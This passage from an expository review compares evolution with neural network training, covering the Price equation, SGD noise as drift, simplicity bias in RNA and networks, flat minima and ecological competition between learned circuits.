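| Adam | A separate scale for each parameter, estimated from past gradients | Downhill slope of the loss | Momentum, a tendency to continue in the direction of earlier steps |

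Newton's method illustrates the metric's role by dividing the slope by the curvature to set the step. For the loss (θ − 3)² at θ = 0, the downhill slope is 6 and the curvature is 2, so the step is 3, which reaches the minimum at once. Frank notes that a population's covariance matrix plays the same role, because a narrow, sharply curved distribution allows little movement.

A network in training has only one list of parameters, so its variance is zero and the covariance term should vanish. Frank replies that the update depends only on M, f, b and the noise. In a population M is a covariance matrix, but mathematically it is just a matrix that rescales distances, and it can come from elsewhere. As a population becomes more concentrated, the slopes of fitness turn into ordinary gradients. The algebra therefore works for a network too, but M has a different source, since an engineer chooses the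 learning rate while a species' covariances are a product of evolution.

Frank describes the law as a way of dividing change into parts, "not an empirical hypothesis". Every possible update satisfies it. If someone trained a network by setting its parameters to arbitrary numbers, the whole change would count as bias. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield had earlier criticised the Price equation as a mere tautology. Frank regards its generality as a strength, and LaGatta similarly argues that a general theorem cannot explain anything by itself but can help people organise and interpret data.

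Grimmer calls the law "taxonomic rather than generative". It can sort an algorithm's parts into categories, but it cannot identify a mode of reproduction or a fitness landscape that would produce the algorithm. It also cannot rule out any algorithm as a model of evolution.

Breeders using Lande's equation estimate the G-matrix from relatives, measure the strength of selection and make a forecast of the next generation that could be wrong. Frank's law, by contrast, gives forecasts only after someone has supplied M, f and b from another theory.

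### Which training runs could be a lineage?

Frank's law gives no criterion for whether an algorithm faithfully simulates evolution, and Grimmer tries to provide one. The criterion builds on the equations for a cloud of asexual genotypes. The centre of the cloud represents the network's parameters, the variance σ² acts as the learning rate, and mutation adds μ² to the variance each generation. Each generation may face a different environment, just as each step of SGD uses a different sample of data.

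To stop the learning rate from rising without limit, Grimmer follows only part of the cloud, choosing a smaller sub-population at random after each generation. Its centre will usually differ from the centre of the whole cloud, so the choice makes the average genotype jump. Grimmer identifies these jumps with genetic drift. Their variance must be

w²_g = μ² − (σ²_(g+1) − σ²_g)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.10 and μ² is 0.01, so the cloud has a variance of 0.11 after mutation. To lower the learning rate to 0.09, we must divide the cloud into sub-populations that each have a variance of 0.09, which leaves a variance of 0.02 among their centres. The noise variance for this step is therefore 0.02, compared with 0.01 at a constant learning rate. The learning rate cannot rise above 0.11 in one step, because that is the cloud's total variance after mutation.

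Grimmer proves that if noise follows this rule, a large collection of such lineages can reproduce the evolution of the whole population, provided that lineages that accumulate more fitness are given more weight. The proof requires the assumptions behind the original equations and also that a genotype's fitness does not depend on how common it is.

Most common algorithms need only extra noise and sometimes a small change in timing. Adam needs a larger change because its momentum can keep it moving in the direction of earlier gradients even when the current gradient is zero, whereas a lineage with no fitness gradient can move only by drift. Grimmer's modified version uses the earlier gradients to stretch the cloud in their direction, so momentum strengthens any current selection but cannot produce movement without it.

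Grimmer tested the modified Adam on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with a narrow, curved ridge leading to a peak. Noisy gradient ascent with equal variance in all directions had to take such small steps that mutation outweighed selection. Noisy Adam and the modified Adam both climbed the ridge. This shows that the modified Adam still works on a problem with two parameters, but not that it would train a large network equally well.

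Grimmer's result is the strongest of the four as a link to biology, because it starts from reproduction, mutation and selection and excludes some algorithms. However, the organisms in the cloud are hypothetical. The computer calculates the gradient by backpropagation, without any competing genotypes, so a training run can simulate a lineage without being one. The result also leaves the choice of sub-populations very open. Even following one randomly chosen individual in each generation, which gives a pure random walk, counts as faithful. One simulated lineage may therefore be a poor guide to what the whole population would do.

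### Is the noise in SGD genetic drift?

SGD's noise comes from the choice of training examples, so its pattern depends on the data. Suppose half of the examples push two parameters up together and the other half push both down equally hard. The average gradient for each parameter is zero, but SGD will still move them up and down together. The small random mutations in the models of Whitelam and Kucharavy would move the two parameters independently. If a network fits every example perfectly, each example's gradient is zero and SGD's noise disappears, while mutations continue.

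In Grimmer's framework, the choice of examples corresponds to a changing environment, not to drift. A dry year may favour deep roots and waxy leaves, and a wet year may favour the opposite, so the two traits move together even if neither has an advantage in the long run. Genetic drift corresponds to the additional noise in Grimmer's equation. The comparison therefore holds, but calling ordinary SGD noise "drift" is a mistake.

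The type of noise may not matter for some purposes. The mutation models are good enough for arguments that depend only on the average direction of change. Kucharavy and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the distribution of the noise has little effect on how well a network generalises to new data. But a model would need the correct pattern of noise to support an argument about which parameters change together.

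### A population can split

Evolution can turn one species into two. For example, the loss (θ² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1 and a hump between them at 0. A population centred on the hump will divide, and half of it will move to each minimum. The mean stays at 0, as the Price equation implies, but soon there are no organisms near it. A network that starts at 0.01 will go to 1. In a landscape with billions of dimensions, a population would have many chances to split this way, so it might resemble a collection of training runs more than a single one.

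One reply is to assume that genes keep mixing throughout the population, which prevents it from splitting. That makes the equations match again, but only by excluding the behaviour in question. Grimmer's approach is better because it follows one asexual lineage at a time. Some lineages go to −1 and others to 1, and together they make up the divided population.

The population then corresponds to a set of training runs. In a population, fitness determines how much each lineage contributes to later generations, whereas runs with different random seeds do not normally compete or reproduce. The framework also assumes that fitness does not depend on the rest of the population, so it leaves out cases where organisms diverge because they compete for the same food. These omissions may be harmless when studying how a single lineage gains fitness, but they are serious when studying diversity.

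### The same form can hide different dynamics

Processes whose equations have the same form can still behave differently over time. In Lande's equation, selection can use up the variation it depends on. In the example with traits 0 and 1, the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.24 in one generation and reaches zero once the fitter type has taken over. Evolution then stops unless new mutations arise. Gradient descent need not use up its kernel. For the straight line a + bx, the kernel stays at 1 + x × x′ however long training lasts. In most networks the kernel changes because the parameters move, and a single network can have a large kernel without any variation.

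A shared gradient term may also be less significant than it looks. If a search method can detect only the local slope of the landscape and treats all directions alike, the gradient is the only direction it can single out. Many quite different methods would therefore match gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps. Real training uses larger steps, and Kucharavy and colleagues point out that high learning rates appear critical for generalisation. The limit can also hide differences between optimisers that matter to engineers, such as Adam's speed.

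The best reply is that a match over one step still supports some conclusions. A breeder can use a G-matrix to predict which traits will change along with the one under selection, and a researcher can use a kernel to predict which outputs will change along with the ones being trained. Both predictions become less reliable as the G-matrix or kernel changes.

Defenders of the comparison also argue that their main evidence is a pattern found in both fields, not the equations. In many species, most heritable variation lies along a few combinations of traits, and engineers can often adapt a large pretrained model by adjusting it in relatively few directions. The equations work with any covariance matrix and any kernel, so they allow this pattern but do not require it. If evolution and training both tend to produce it, the explanation must be how they shape those matrices over many steps.

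## Theory and measurement: why both processes favour simple and robust solutions

The outcome of a long search depends on both its update rule and the space it searches. In evolution, mutation changes genotypes but selection acts on phenotypes, and many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. In neural networks, training changes parameters but the loss depends only on the function the network computes (the output it gives for each input), and many parameter settings can produce the same function.

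An RNA molecule is a string of four kinds of chemical letter, and it folds because some letters bond with others. There are about 10¹⁸ possible strings of 30 letters but only about 3 million possible patterns of bonds, so on average several hundred billion strings fold into each pattern. In a neural network, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes many parameters but leaves the network's function the same.

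Individual outputs differ enormously from the averages. The physicist Ard Louis and colleagues have measured how unevenly genotypes are spread over phenotypes, and parameters over functions. They found that simple outputs take up far more of both genotype space and parameter space than complex ones do.

### Why simple outputs are common

*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains the bias towards simplicity with a monkey typing at random. To type the 1,000-digit sequence 010101…, the monkey has to hit 1,000 correct keys in a row. If its typing is instead run as a computer program, it only has to type a 21-character program that prints "01" 500 times. An irregular sequence has no such short program, so it remains extremely unlikely.

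The length of the shortest program that produces an output x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x). No algorithm can compute it in general, so researchers estimate it from how far a description of the output can be compressed. If the map is itself simple and has many more inputs than outputs, the probability that a random input produces x obeys a limit:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. If a is 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit about a thousandfold. Complex outputs must therefore be rare, though some simple ones may be rare too.

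*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) gives a more concrete explanation for genomes, using a model that divides each genotype into a part that the phenotype constrains and a part that is free to vary. Suppose a simple shape requires particular letters at 10 of 30 positions and a complex one at 20. The simple shape leaves 10 more positions free, so about a million (4¹⁰) times as many genotypes produce it.

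### Proteins and RNA

Many proteins bind together in clusters. Johnston and colleagues analysed 34,287 of these clusters from a public database and measured each one's complexity by counting the different contact surfaces it needs. The common clusters were simple and much more symmetric than the full range of possible clusters.

Proteins might be symmetric because symmetry is useful to them, so the researchers also simulated evolution with square tiles that stick together, and made fitness depend only on the number of tiles. There are 13,079,255 possible shapes with 16 tiles, all equally fit in the simulation. The 17 most symmetric make up about a millionth of them, yet they accounted for about 30% of the shapes that took over a population. Random sampling of genomes, without selection, predicted how often each shape would take over.

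The RNA structures that random sequences produce can be compared with those found in nature. Among natural molecules of 30 letters, Johnston and colleagues found 17,603 of the 3 million possible structures. A structure's frequency in nature correlated with its frequency among random sequences, with a coefficient of 0.71. For 100-letter molecules, which they sorted into broader shape classes, the correlation was 0.92. Martin and colleagues cite a result for 126-letter molecules. Of about 10¹² possible broad shapes, 68 appear in a database of functional RNA, and all 68 are among the 96 shapes that random sequences produce most often.

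Selection still matters, because a random sequence with the right shape would probably not do the molecule's job. But selection can act only on variants that arise. Suppose a useful phenotype appears once in 10,000 mutations and a better one once in a billion. The first will usually have spread through the population long before the second appears. Louis and a colleague named this effect the "arrival of the frequent". Martin and colleagues reproduced it with biomorphs, the branching stick figures that Richard Dawkins invented to demonstrate the power of selection. Over a range of fitness values, the more frequent figure took over first, even though a fitter one was possible.

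Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak for traits that many genes affect, where a population already contains plenty of variation in every direction. Breeders use Lande's equation for those traits, so the two theories apply best to different kinds of trait.

### Simple functions in networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied the same limit to a small network with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. Seven such inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They set the parameters at random up to 10¹⁰ times, without training, and recorded the function each time. Some functions came up repeatedly, and these were all simple. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Extrapolating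 from the sample, they estimated that the probabilities of functions span 39 orders of magnitude.

Training might override this bias, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with random sampling of parameters. Their networks learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits using 10,000 images, and then labelled 100 new ones. A network that fits the training images perfectly could still label the new ones in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways. Yet the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of a million SGD runs and 90% of the random samples. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. The researchers could not sample parameters until some fitted 10,000 images, so they used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

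This kind of correlation does not show that the bias causes good generalisation, so Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) varied the bias in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They used a type of artificial neuron for which larger random starting weights make complex functions more likely, which weakens the bias towards simple ones. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. Networks with the weaker bias did much worse than those with the stronger bias on simple targets, even though both fitted the training data perfectly. Both did badly on very complex targets.

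Even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. This bias still failed because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the network with the stronger bias, the probability of each function fell fast enough to cancel that growth, so simple and complex functions were about equally likely overall. In the network with the weaker bias, it fell too slowly, so complex functions were more likely overall.

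### How much does training add?

Other experiments found a larger role for training. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein guessed parameters at random until a network fitted up to 32 training images. These networks generalised worse than those trained by SGD, and widening the networks helped SGD but hardly helped guessing.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. Guessing parameter settings is hopeless with hundreds of images, so they borrowed a method from statistical physics, a random walk that steers away from results it has already reached often. They used it to estimate how many parameter settings give each combination of training and test accuracy in networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. The table gives the accuracy of their basic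 network on new images of handwritten digits, where guessing the digit would give 10%.

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent on all the data | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as data grows. This is true of the gap in percentage points, but the trend in the ratio of errors depends on the training method. Randomly sampled networks make 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained by full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4 over the same range. The map from parameters to functions explains much of why networks generalise, but training also makes a separate contribution at these dataset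 sizes.

A preference for simple functions also helps only if the true function is simple. Classical learning theory has theorems that connect the simplicity of a whole class of models with generalisation. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that there is no such theorem for the simplicity of an individual model, and argue that the word "simplicity" makes an assumption look like an established principle. The assumption may well be true of photographs and handwriting, but it is an assumption about the world, which neither the RNA results nor the network results can establish.

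### Robustness to mutation

Simple phenotypes also tend to be robust. In the example with 30 letters, a random mutation has a one in three chance of changing a letter that the simple shape needs, and a two in three chance of changing one that the complex shape needs. Martin and colleagues found that the robustness of a biomorph phenotype increases with the logarithm of its frequency.

Biologists call a set of genotypes with the same phenotype a neutral network if single mutations connect them. The term is unrelated to neural networks. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, by van Nimwegen and colleagues, found that a population on such a network gathers where genotypes have many neutral neighbours, because individuals at the network's edges lose more offspring to harmful mutations.

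This requires a population that is large and mutates often enough to contain many variants at once. Altenberg (2015), in *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, adds that the result depends on how mutation works. Under "house of cards" mutation, where a mutant's properties are unrelated to its parent's, robustness cannot evolve. Sexual mixing seems to help, because *The Effect of Recombination on the Neutral Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2008) found in simulations on random neutral networks that it also concentrates a population in the robust regions.

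A strain that is more robust to mutations can outcompete one that reproduces faster. Suppose one strain replicates 1.5 times as fast as another, but 80% of its mutations are lethal, compared with 30% for the slower strain. If offspring carry U new mutations on average, the share without a lethal one is e^(−0.8U) for the fast strain and e^(−0.3U) for the slow one. The slow strain wins when U is above about 0.8.

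Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this "survival of the flattest" in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). Their organisms were computer programs that copied themselves and competed for processor time. The researchers evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the organism from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower organism, which occupied a lower but flatter peak of the fitness landscape, won once the rate was high enough.

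The effect is real, but it may need extreme conditions. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions with varied starting conditions. The slower organism took over at an average of about 2.0 mutations per genome, compared with 1.4 in the original data. Poliovirus has about 0.8 and HIV about 0.2, so if the comparison with programs is fair, few natural viruses may mutate fast enough. In a simulation from *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, steep populations beat flat ones in every pairing except one, where the steep population was close to the highest mutation rate it could survive. However, *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* notes that later researchers extended Wilke's experiments to viruses that infect bacteria.

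### Flat minima

Machine learning has a similar idea. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Many researchers have reported that networks in flat minima generalise better, and the noise in SGD could act like mutation by pushing networks out of sharp minima.

Valle Pérez and colleagues report a 2017 objection by Dinh and colleagues that rescaling the parameters can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one. For example, suppose a toy network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and should reproduce the input, so its loss is (ab − 1)². The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both have zero loss and compute the same function. Adding 0.01 to b raises the loss to 0.0001 in the first case and to 0.01 in the second. The second minimum is a hundred times as sharp in that direction, although the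 two networks will generalise identically.

Gradient descent does behave differently near the two minima. With a learning rate of 0.1, it can settle at the first, but near the second it overshoots by more at every step. Training can therefore favour flat minima for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

Biologists do not face this objection in the same form, because a mutation that replaces one genetic letter with another is a physical event, and nobody can choose different units for it. By contrast, flatness in a neural network has a definite meaning only after someone specifies the size and direction of the disturbance.

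Flatness measures that account for rescaling have tracked generalisation better. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Wu and colleagues used misleading training data to raise a network's test error from a few percent to nearly 100%. The error closely tracked a more careful measure of flatness. Pakman and colleagues write in a 2026 review that flatness often correlates with generalisation but that its causal role is disputed. Simple functions may generalise well because they are simple, and their minima may look flat because the functions occupy large volumes of parameter space.

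Survival of the flattest would not explain generalisation even if it applied to training. It concerns resistance to mutations, and an organism that tolerates mutations well can still die in a drought. Generalisation means coping with new inputs, which correspond to new environments rather than to changes in the genotype.

Separately trained networks also tend to be connected by paths along which the loss stays low. In the toy network, the straight line from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) crosses a ridge where the loss reaches 4.1, but the curve ab = 1 joins the same two points at zero loss. High-dimensional fitness landscapes similarly offer paths around valleys. The analogy with neutral networks in biology is looser, because genotypes on a neutral network share a phenotype, while neural networks along a low-loss path share only their performance on the training data and may give different outputs for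 new inputs. They are more like a set of genotypes that are equally fit now but could differ in fitness if conditions changed.

### Do a few directions do most of the work?

The G-matrix in Lande's equation often has low rank, or nearly so, because many traits vary together. If a bird's beak length, beak depth and leg length all mostly follow body size, the three traits vary almost as one. Some writers see the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a particular task. In 2020 Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta fine-tuned language models by changing the parameters only within a small random subspace. Larger pretrained models needed a subspace with fewer dimensions to reach 90% of the usual performance.

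These two findings measure different things. In three-dimensional space, a random line will almost always hit a given infinite plane but almost never another given line. Similarly, a small random subspace is likely to contain a good solution if the set of good solutions is huge. The fine-tuning result therefore shows that the task places few constraints on the parameters, another sign of a many-to-one map. A low-rank G-matrix instead shows that variation concentrates in particular directions. A better counterpart to the G-matrix would be the tangent kernel, and researchers could check directly whether a few directions dominate it.

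Commenters on the comparison have also questioned the biology. One pointed out that biologists know very little about how G-matrices differ between populations or change over time, because measuring them takes so much manual work. Physical trade-offs could also produce correlated traits, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be in a language model.

Another doubt is whether selection arranges genomes so that common mutations produce useful variation. A gene that improves future variation usually spreads only if it also helps its carrier now, or if it stays close on the genome to the good mutations it makes possible. Strong selection on asexual organisms may be an exception, and asexual reproduction is arguably more like training than sexual reproduction is. The defender of the comparison largely agreed, but replied that populations can become more adaptable without being selected for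 adaptability. Harmless mutations let a population move among genotypes with the same phenotype, and some of those genotypes are fewer mutations away from useful new phenotypes.

### From networks back to genomes

*Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) applies ideas from machine learning to biology, whereas most borrowing goes the other way. According to classical statistics, a model with too many parameters will memorise its data and do badly on new cases. Large networks often show a different pattern, called double descent. As parameters are added, the error on new data falls, rises to a peak where the model has just enough parameters to fit its data exactly, and then falls again.

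Genes switch one another on and off through regulatory networks. Frank treats the connections in these networks as parameters, past environments as the training data, and new environments as the test. More complex regulation should then produce more general solutions, so yeast should generalise better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than single cells. Double descent also occurs over training time, so old regulatory circuits should generalise better than recently evolved ones.

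These predictions are new, unlike what most uses of the analogy provide, but Frank offers no new data to test them. The prediction that complexity always helps assumes that all these organisms are already past the peak of the error curve, because extra parameters can make generalisation worse near the peak. Nobody can check this assumption without a way to count the past environments that make up a species' training data, and it is unclear how to do that.

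The results of the proposed comparisons between species could have other explanations. Yeast and bacteria differ in much more than the complexity of their regulation, and old circuits may be general because narrow ones did not last. Frank cites earlier work in which simulated circuits generalised to new environments after evolving in varied ones, so varied environments could also explain generality. A fairer test would evolve circuits of different sizes in the same environments and then compare them in new ones.

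### Evolution, or any large search?

The simplicity bias has the features of a structural parallel. Genotypes correspond to parameters, phenotypes correspond to functions, and the same formula relates probability to complexity in both evolution and neural networks. Researchers can measure each part, and Mingard and colleagues showed, by varying the starting weights, that changing the bias changes the outcome. The parallel also led to a successful prediction when Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis applied to networks a limit that Camargo and Louis had already helped to test on RNA.

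But the parallel is between two maps, not between evolution and training. The formula comes from the theory of computation and also describes systems of differential equations and a model from financial mathematics, so someone could have predicted the bias in neural networks without knowing any evolutionary theory. Random sampling, which involves no heredity or selection, is enough to produce it.

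Evolution and training favour robust solutions for partly different reasons. Any random search will spend more time in large regions than in small ones, and large regions tend to be robust. Survival of the flattest also requires a population in which fragile lineages lose offspring and robust ones replace them. A single training run has no such population. If it avoids sharp minima, it does so because its steps overshoot them or its noise carries it out of them. An engineer therefore cannot use the mutation rates at which robust organisms win to predict which learning rates will lead to flat minima.

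## Controlled experiments: niches and competition inside a network

A single training run has no population of networks, but its one network has many parts that could do the same job. Early in training, the network contains the beginnings of several solutions to its task, and by the end it may rely on only a few. Some researchers compare these partial solutions to species competing in an ecosystem. Experimenters can test this comparison directly by strengthening or removing a partial solution and then training the network again.

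### Competition between species

A species' niche is the set of conditions and resources that allow it to persist. According to the principle of competitive exclusion, two species that depend on the same limited resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely, because the one that uses it better eventually displaces the other.

The standard equations for competition bear the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who worked in the 1920s. For two species with population sizes N₁ and N₂, they are

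dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (1 − (N₂ + bN₁)/K₂)

Here r is a species' growth rate when it is rare, and K is the number of individuals the environment can support if the species lives there alone. The number a is the effect of one member of species 2 on species 1, relative to the effect of one more member of species 1, and b is the same ratio for the effect of species 1 on species 2.

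Suppose K₁ is 100 and K₂ is 80. If the species mostly eat different food, so that a and b are both 0.5, they coexist at populations of 80 and 40. If their niches are identical, a and b are both 1. Species 2 then stops growing when the two populations add up to 80, but species 1 keeps growing until they add up to 100, so species 2 dies out even if it started with more members. If a and b are both 1.5, each species harms the other more than itself. Neither can invade once the other is established, and the winner depends on the starting numbers.

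New organisms need parents, so in all these cases a species' population size multiplies the whole right-hand side of its equation, and a species with no members stays at zero.

### Circles that live and die

*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied this picture to networks that learn addition modulo p, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by p. With p = 12, for example, 9 + 5 = 2, as on a clock. Most of its experiments used p = 59. Each of the 59 numbers had an embedding, a list of 128 adjustable values, and a small network took the embeddings of two numbers and produced their sum modulo 59. The network trained on 80% of the possible sums.

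Earlier researchers had found that networks which generalise on this task arrange the numbers in circles. In a circle of frequency 1, the numbers go round in order. In a circle of frequency 2, the gap between consecutive numbers is twice as wide, and so on. With 59 numbers there are 29 different circles. The random starting embeddings contain a faint trace of each circle. Ding and colleagues measure the strength of each trace with a Fourier transform and call it the circle's signal. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step, so a circle fades unless training keeps reinforcing it. By the end, three to five circles usually had strong signals and the rest had almost vanished.

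To find out which circles survive, the researchers took 10 starting embeddings and trained a network from each one 50 times, varying the other random choices. Circles with stronger initial signals survived more often (correlation 0.85). When the researchers made one circle's signal much stronger than average before training, that circle survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. In another test, they gave two circles strong signals and reduced the others to almost nothing. The stronger of the two always survived, but one of the very faint circles sometimes recovered during training.

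Circles whose signals shrank least in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier using both the initial signal and this early change separated survivors from losers with 83.8% accuracy. That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what fraction of the cases were survivors. If 3 to 5 of 29 circles survive, predicting that every circle will die would be right 83% to 90% of the time.

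Ding and colleagues describe a strong initial signal as a form of fitness, but in the equations it corresponds most closely to population size. A larger starting population determines which species wins only when each species harms the other more than itself, as in the example with a and b at 1.5. The perturbation test therefore shows the value of a head start rather than survival of the fittest. The early change in the signal is closer to fitness, although a biologist would divide it by the size of the signal to get a growth rate.

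If the ecological analogy holds, more resources should also support more species. Ding and colleagues treated embedding size as the resource and found that more circles survived as they raised it from 16 to 128 values per number. Weight decay controlled how scarce the resource was. Without weight decay, every circle survived and the network failed to generalise. As they increased it, the number of survivors gradually fell. More circles also survived when they raised p, but this is weaker evidence because a larger p also adds competitors and makes the task harder.

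The surviving circles also depend on one another. A trained network could not do the task when the researchers kept only one of its circles. Its error was still considerable with two circles and close to zero with three. But a network that started with only the two circles that had come out strongest in an earlier run learned the task very well with just those two. Networks that started with two randomly chosen circles had more trouble and ended with at least three.

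### Do the ecologists' equations fit?

Ding and colleagues next tried to describe the changing signals with an equation inspired by Lotka and Volterra's model of predators and prey. It has a term for each circle and a term for each pair of circles. For 29 circles, that makes 435 pair terms if each circle also pairs with itself. The equation matched the measured rates of change almost perfectly. But when they used it to calculate how the signals would develop from their starting values, errors accumulated and the calculation soon became unstable. The equation had so many coefficients that it had overfitted the data.

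They then removed the pair terms, which left a linear equation:

dx_i/dt = Σ A_ij x_j + b_i

Here x_i is the signal of circle i, A_ij is the effect of circle j on it, and b_i is a constant. This simpler equation fit the signals well over the first 1,000 steps, after which weight decay dominated. It still fit reasonably well when the researchers forced most of the coefficients to be zero. They did not find the linear form very surprising, because the neural tangent kernel gives linear dynamics for sufficiently wide networks.

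The comparison was somewhat unfair to the ecological model. In the true competition equations, the growth of circle i would depend only on pairs that include circle i. Each circle would then have one growth rate and 29 interaction coefficients, for a total of 30, the same number as in the linear equation. This stricter version might have been more stable than the one that failed.

However, another of their experiments also counts against the strict version. They set every circle except the strongest to zero in the starting embedding and trained the network. Some of the missing circles came back, and the network ended up with four. The competition equations do not allow this, because an extinct species has no members left to reproduce, but the linear equation does, because the constant or the other circles can raise a signal from zero. Gradient descent will strengthen a circle that lowers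 the loss even if its signal starts at zero.

The comparison passes two of the five tests fairly well. Researchers can measure the signals and the resource, and changing either affects survival in the direction that ecology suggests. The comparison also led to a correct prediction about larger embeddings, though that prediction requires little ecology. It fails the test of preconditions, because circles do not reproduce, and it does worse than a simpler native model. Circles do compete, but the Lotka-Volterra equations are not a structural parallel for how they compete.

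### Strategies that compete and cooperate

In-context learning sometimes appears during training and later disappears, which looks like one strategy driving out another. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025) traced this pattern to particular parts of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

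Each input contained two images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third image that the network had to label. The third image always showed the same character as one of the first two, and each character kept its label throughout training. The network could therefore copy the label of the matching image, which is in-context learning, or use the pairing of character and label it had learned in training. Surprisingly, it ended up with a mixture. It used the learned pairing, but this worked only if the character's label appeared somewhere in the input.

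Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the input to see which strategy the network was using. Early in training the network gave the swapped label, as expected from in-context learning, and later it gave the label it had learned. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

The two strategies competed for the first of the network's two layers but shared the second. In-context learning required the first layer's units to pass on information from the previous item in the input, whereas recall required them to attend to their own position. Both strategies used the second layer in nearly the same way. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, their behaviour hardly changed, except in versions from the very beginning of training.

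Sharing helped in-context learning. The network learned very slowly on data that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the finished second layer from an ordinary run. That layer might have helped only because in-context learning had already shaped it, so they repeated the test with layers from a network trained only on data suited to recall. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Once recall had fully formed, in-context learning did not appear at all.

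Singh and colleagues summarised these interactions in a simple loss:

loss = (error of in-context learning + μ) × (error of recall) + α × overlap

The overlap is zero only if one strategy loses its part of the first layer, and α sets the strength of this competition. The errors also depend on some shared parameters, which represent the second layer. In-context learning has fewer parameters to learn in this model, so it develops faster. But if μ is above zero, only perfect recall can bring the loss to zero, so recall eventually takes over.

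The model implies that in-context learning should last if it can do the task as well as recall can, which corresponds to μ = 0. The researchers tested this by making the matching image in the input identical to the third image, instead of a different drawing of the same character, and in-context learning persisted. The same change kept it from fading in a 12-layer transformer, although in networks that large it fades slowly even without the change.

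This is better evidence for competition between circuits than the study of circles, because the researchers located the contested part and used their model to change which circuit won. But it isn't evidence for ecological theory. The word "coopetition" comes from game theory, where it describes competitors who also cooperate, and the model is an ordinary loss that gradient descent minimises. The closest ecological idea may be succession, in which pioneer plants prepare the ground for a later forest, although here the half-built later strategy helped the earlier one to form.

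### Specialists and generalists

Some large language models use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Each expert learns only from the tokens it receives, so it can specialise. If one expert starts slightly ahead, it may receive more tokens, improve faster and receive still more, until the router stops using the others. Engineers commonly add a penalty for uneven use to prevent this.

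In the competition equations, species coexist when each limits its own growth more than it limits its rival's. The penalty similarly holds back an expert that receives too many tokens. But an even workload does not show that the experts have separate niches, because a router that assigned tokens at random would also balance the load, and all the experts would learn much the same thing. Better evidence would be that removing one expert makes the model worse at particular kinds of input.

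*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a forum post, uses ecological terms to describe what happens when developers alternate between training objectives. According to the post, the result depends on whether the network can tell the objectives apart and whether the same circuits are useful for all of them. If the same circuits are useful, training should produce an "ecological generalist", a single mechanism that works for every objective. If the objectives conflict but are easy to tell apart, the network may develop specialists and switch between them. If they conflict and are hard to tell apart, each phase of training partly overwrites the last. One commenter objected that nothing in training would teach a network when to switch unless the phases overlap or keep alternating.

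Another commenter described an experiment that tested part of this idea. Researchers trained transformers on a set of regression problems and gradually replaced the problems. The networks either learned a general method or kept memorising solutions to the current set, and memorising was more likely when the problems changed slowly. This fits the idea that a population can keep adapting to slow change, while rapid change favours generalists. A simpler explanation is that slow change gives the networks more training steps to memorise each set. The commenter did not think the cause was clear.

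### Strategies that spread through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has something closer to a population than circles or experts do, because a model makes many attempts at a task and each strategy accounts for some share of them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a 1997 theorem by the economists Börgers and Sarin that connects a simple learning rule with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the shares of competing variants change.

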